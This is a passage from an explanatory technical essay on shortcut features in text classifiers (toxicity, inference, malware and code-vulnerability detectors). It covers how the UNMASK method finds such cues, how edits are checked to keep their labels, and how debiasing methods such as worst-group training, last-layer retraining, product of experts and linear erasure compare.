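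The researchers are right about the words, but the test didn't establish this. An edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to leave or add other signs of dislike, and the classifier can use those. The claim in the paper's appendix that models "have learned to ignore" such words therefore doesn't follow. When the researchers erased the directions for eight of these cues from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

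A real shortcut could go undetected in the same way if the edited text still contained another cue that was enough to produce the same prediction. The Sophos version of LIME had the same weakness.

UNMASK confirmed all ten cues it selected in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities. The strongest was a rule for derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", with a shift of 67 points. "Stupid" also appears in the rules for film reviews, where UNMASK found no shortcut. But an insult expresses toxicity much as "terrible" expresses dislike. A comment without its insult may no longer be toxic, and a classifier should then change its answer.

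Identity words can become a shortcut because hostile comments often name the group they attack, so a classifier may learn to treat the name itself as abuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined which words a language model places close together in its internal representation. The neighbours of "black" were mostly other colours before the model was trained on toxicity data, but afterwards they included obscenities, insults and the names of other targeted groups.

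Six of UNMASK's ten cues for comments contained identity words. Together they covered six of the eight identities in the notes, missing only "male" and "female", although UNMASK had no access to the notes. The top ten results of a simpler search for words correlated with toxicity were all insults. Removing the identity cues lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. Some of that drop may be due to the removal of insults from the same comments, because GPT-4o removed as many of the listed cues as it could from each one. When it removed only one cue at a time, nine of the ten cues still passed on BERT.

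### Who decides that an edit kept the label?

UNMASK's test works only if the correct label stays the same after the text is edited. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label (49 of 50 for comments and 45 of 50 for sentence pairs).

Wrong labels on just 10% of the edited pairs could explain the result for negation. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good classifier should lose most of its confidence in contradiction. Suppose the probability it gives to contradiction falls by 80 points on those edits and doesn't change on the rest. The average shift is then $0.10\times80=8$ points, about the same as the 7.9 measured for negation, even though this classifier uses no shortcut.

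That is close to a worst case. The five failures among sentence pairs were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", and on a lenient reading all 50 edits kept their labels. Wrong labels also can't fully explain the shifts for shared words, which were between 11 and 15 points, because at a rate of 10% they could contribute at most 10. RoBERTa's results are further evidence. It received the same edits and is more accurate than BERT, so wrong labels should have shifted it at least as much, but for three of the contradiction cues it shifted much less.

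Rewording may also lower a model's confidence without changing the label, because the model was trained on the original sentences and their labels but not on the edited versions. The tiny shifts for film reviews suggest that this effect is small. Ravuru and Srivastava could have measured it for MNLI by rewriting sentences just as heavily but keeping the negation.

Negation is a harder case because readers often need the word "not", as Joshi and colleagues pointed out. In one of their examples, the premise is that a sum compounds over time and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow". Deleting "not" removes the contradiction, so an edit that preserves the contradiction has to use something like "will stay flat" instead. If the classifier gets the edited version wrong, it may rely too much on negation, or it may just handle the new wording poorly.

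People also find it hard to judge whether a word is a shortcut. The workers who checked Wang and colleagues' lists accepted "cannot" as a shortcut in Yelp reviews, and those who checked a similar list by Chew and colleagues accepted "not" in film reviews. Masking these words would make "I cannot recommend it" very hard to classify.

A language model that judges edits may also rely on the shortcut being tested. On 1,350 sentence pairs chosen because people disagreed about them, Qwen3-32B matched the majority's label 80.3% of the time. If the model relies on negation to identify contradictions, it will reject good contradictions that contain no negation. The accepted edits would then be the easiest cases, and the test would underestimate how much the classifier relies on negation.

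### Six ways to remove a cue

Developers of code and prompt-injection detectors have tried to weaken shortcuts by adding edited functions or harmless sentences with trigger words to the training data. Other methods change how the model learns from existing data. Most of these use a rule that identifies the cue, then group training examples by their label and whether they contain the cue.

The `payload` classifier from earlier has four such groups. It classifies by the name alone, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even though its overall accuracy is 94%.

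Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\bigl[\ell(\theta;x,y)\bigr]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on MNLI with six groups, defined by label and whether the example contained negation. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. When they trained BERT until it fitted nearly every example, the method barely improved worst-group accuracy, from 65.7% to 66.4%, because the loss was already close to zero in every group. With training stopped early, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

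Retraining the last layer is cheaper. A network's earlier layers turn a text into a vector $z$, and its last layer turns $z$ into scores. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit that layer again on a small set $B$ with equal numbers from each group:

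$$\min_{W,b}\sum_{(z,y)\in B}\ell(Wz+b,\,y)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert$$

This works if the earlier layers have learned the sound features as well as the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that with bird pictures, using training photos that always showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, warn that a network can discard useful features before the last layer, and they use features from all layers instead.

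If the groups in the `payload` example were equal in size, half the scripts in each class would have the word in their names. The word's weight would drop from 6.09 to zero, leaving the rule that uses only the code. Worst-group accuracy would rise from 0% to 60%, but overall accuracy on the original collection would fall from 94% to 75%.

A product of experts pairs the main model with a simple one that sees only the cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the simple model first and freeze it. They then train the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities,

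$$\hat p(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,b(y\mid x),$$

and use $p$ alone afterwards. Suppose the simple model gives contradiction a probability of 0.53 when it sees a negation. A main model with no opinion already has a loss of $-\ln0.53=0.63$ on such a contradiction, instead of $\ln3=1.10$, so it gains little from learning the cue again. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak model trained on the whole input as the partner, so that nobody has to name the cue.

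Multiplying the two models' predictions assumes that, within each class, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a token that showed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to counteract the other model's predictions. It gave the class suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

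Upweighting errors needs no groups either. The developer trains a model, gives its mistakes on the training data more weight, and trains again. For the `payload` classifier, the mistakes are the 100 malicious scripts without the word and the 20 benign scripts with it, out of 1,000 in each class. Counting each mistake 21 times puts the word in 30% of each class, so the retrained classifier gives it no weight. With a larger factor, the word would become a sign that a script is harmless. Someone who doesn't know the cue has no obvious way to choose the factor.

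Linear erasure deletes the cue from the model's internal representation. If a unit vector $u$ points in the direction that distinguishes texts with the cue, the simplest version replaces $z$ with

$$z'=z-(u\cdot z)\,u.$$

Joshi and colleagues used an iterative version of this method on RoBERTa-large. Erasing a planted "!!" barely affected the model's accuracy, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced its accuracy on the hardest group. Readers need to know which words two sentences share to understand how the sentences are related, and erasure removed that information along with the shortcut.

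Chew and colleagues' method discourages the drift they had seen among neighbouring words. In one version, they add a penalty for moving the model's weights $\theta$ away from their values $\theta_0$ before fine-tuning:

$$\ell(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

They tested the penalty on comments selected so that every training example with the word "people" was toxic. On test comments containing the word, accuracy was 50.3% with ordinary training and 80.9% with the penalty, close to the 82.2% of a model trained on unbiased data. The same idea can help find spurious cues. A word is suspicious if the average effect of its 100 nearest neighbours on a classifier is very different before and after training. Workers judged 53% of the 50 words ranked highest by this method for film reviews to be spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method.

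Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can't correct associations already present in the language model, which limits its use for cues that fit the subject. A model trained on text about computer security has probably learned to associate "payload" with malware, and the penalty would preserve that association.

### A ranking that reverses between tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods using the cues that UNMASK had found. They tested the MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the two sentences always share their words but only half of the pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50%. For comments, they reported worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity.

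| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Comments, BERT | Comments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | – | – | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
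| Upweighting errors | 58.2% | 72.5% | – | – |
| Linear erasure | 57.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 64.6% |

The product of experts with group weights was the best method on HANS and the worst on comments, for both models. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points. Retraining the last layer was best on comments, where it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%. On sentence pairs it was no better than ordinary training, and it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can correct for the cues in comments because they all point to one class, whereas the cues in sentence pairs are spread over three classes.

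The 12.58-point improvement came from the best of several methods, and BERT's score with it varied by about 4.4 points between training runs. The improved BERT still misclassified 45% to 81% of the HANS pairs that aren't entailments, depending on the sentence structure. RoBERTa did better with ordinary training, so using a better language model helped more than any removal method. On comments, however, RoBERTa with ordinary training had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT.

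Linear erasure lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, as expected if the model needs some of the erased cues. Upweighting errors helped BERT on HANS but hurt RoBERTa. The researchers couldn't use upweighting on comments, because BERT made too few mistakes for the second round of training to work.

Reducing a model's reliance on a list of cues doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Retraining BERT's last layer cut the shifts caused by UNMASK's edits by 62% on average, but BERT did no better on HANS. The editing test also had little measurable effect on the final result. Excluding the one cue that BERT failed to confirm on its own raised worst-group accuracy on comments by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

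UNMASK's groups made hand-labelled groups unnecessary. The 71.8% for BERT on comments is close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-labelled groups, and average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%.

Suppressing identity words can also let abuse through. With the product of experts, UNMASK's cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, while the simple list of insults gave 69.3%. UNMASK's version was more accurate than the simpler alternatives on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but less accurate on toxic ones. A site using it would wrongly remove fewer comments that mention gay or black people, but would leave up more of the abuse aimed at them.

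### Adapting the test to file paths and code

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test file paths or code. For paths, the hardest step, judging whether an edit changed the correct label, would be easy and wouldn't need a language model, because renaming a file doesn't change its contents. The exceptions are programs that read their own names and parts of a path that affect behavior, such as the extension.

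The Sophos researchers used a rule for hash-like names to prune their test set, and they could have used it to rename the files instead. The result would depend on the new names, as it did with variables, so it would be reasonable to use the names of other malicious files that don't match the rule.

A developer would need more data to find out where such a cue came from. Hash-like names would pass UNMASK's held-out test, and so would the folder pattern ending in `app.exe` that helped Sophos catch a family of Trojans. Renaming would probably confirm that the detector used both patterns. To see that the hash-like names came from customers' tests and the folder pattern from attackers, the developer would need a record of who supplied each file. The developer could then repeat the statistical test within each source. Balanced retraining would also require harmless files with hash-like names and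 malicious files without them.

In code, a program can rename local variables consistently and check the result by compiling it and running its tests. Removing a cue that is part of a flaw is harder. In the earlier function `greet`, the call to `strcpy` can overflow a buffer, and this loop can do the same without the word:

```c
for (int i = 0; (buf[i] = name[i]) != 0; i++) ;
```

A detector that flags the call but not the loop relies too much on the name `strcpy`. To confirm that the edit kept the flaw, a developer could run the same attack on both versions inside the whole program, rather than relying on a language model to judge.

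UNMASK's rules are single lines of Python that examine text, so they could detect a list of variable names or a very long function. Detecting a missing length check would require tools that follow values through the code. Risse and colleagues found that wrong labels are common in BigVul, and UNMASK would also look for rules that predict those labels. Upweighting errors or training on the worst group could make a detector worse, because the examples it gets wrong may be the mislabeled ones.
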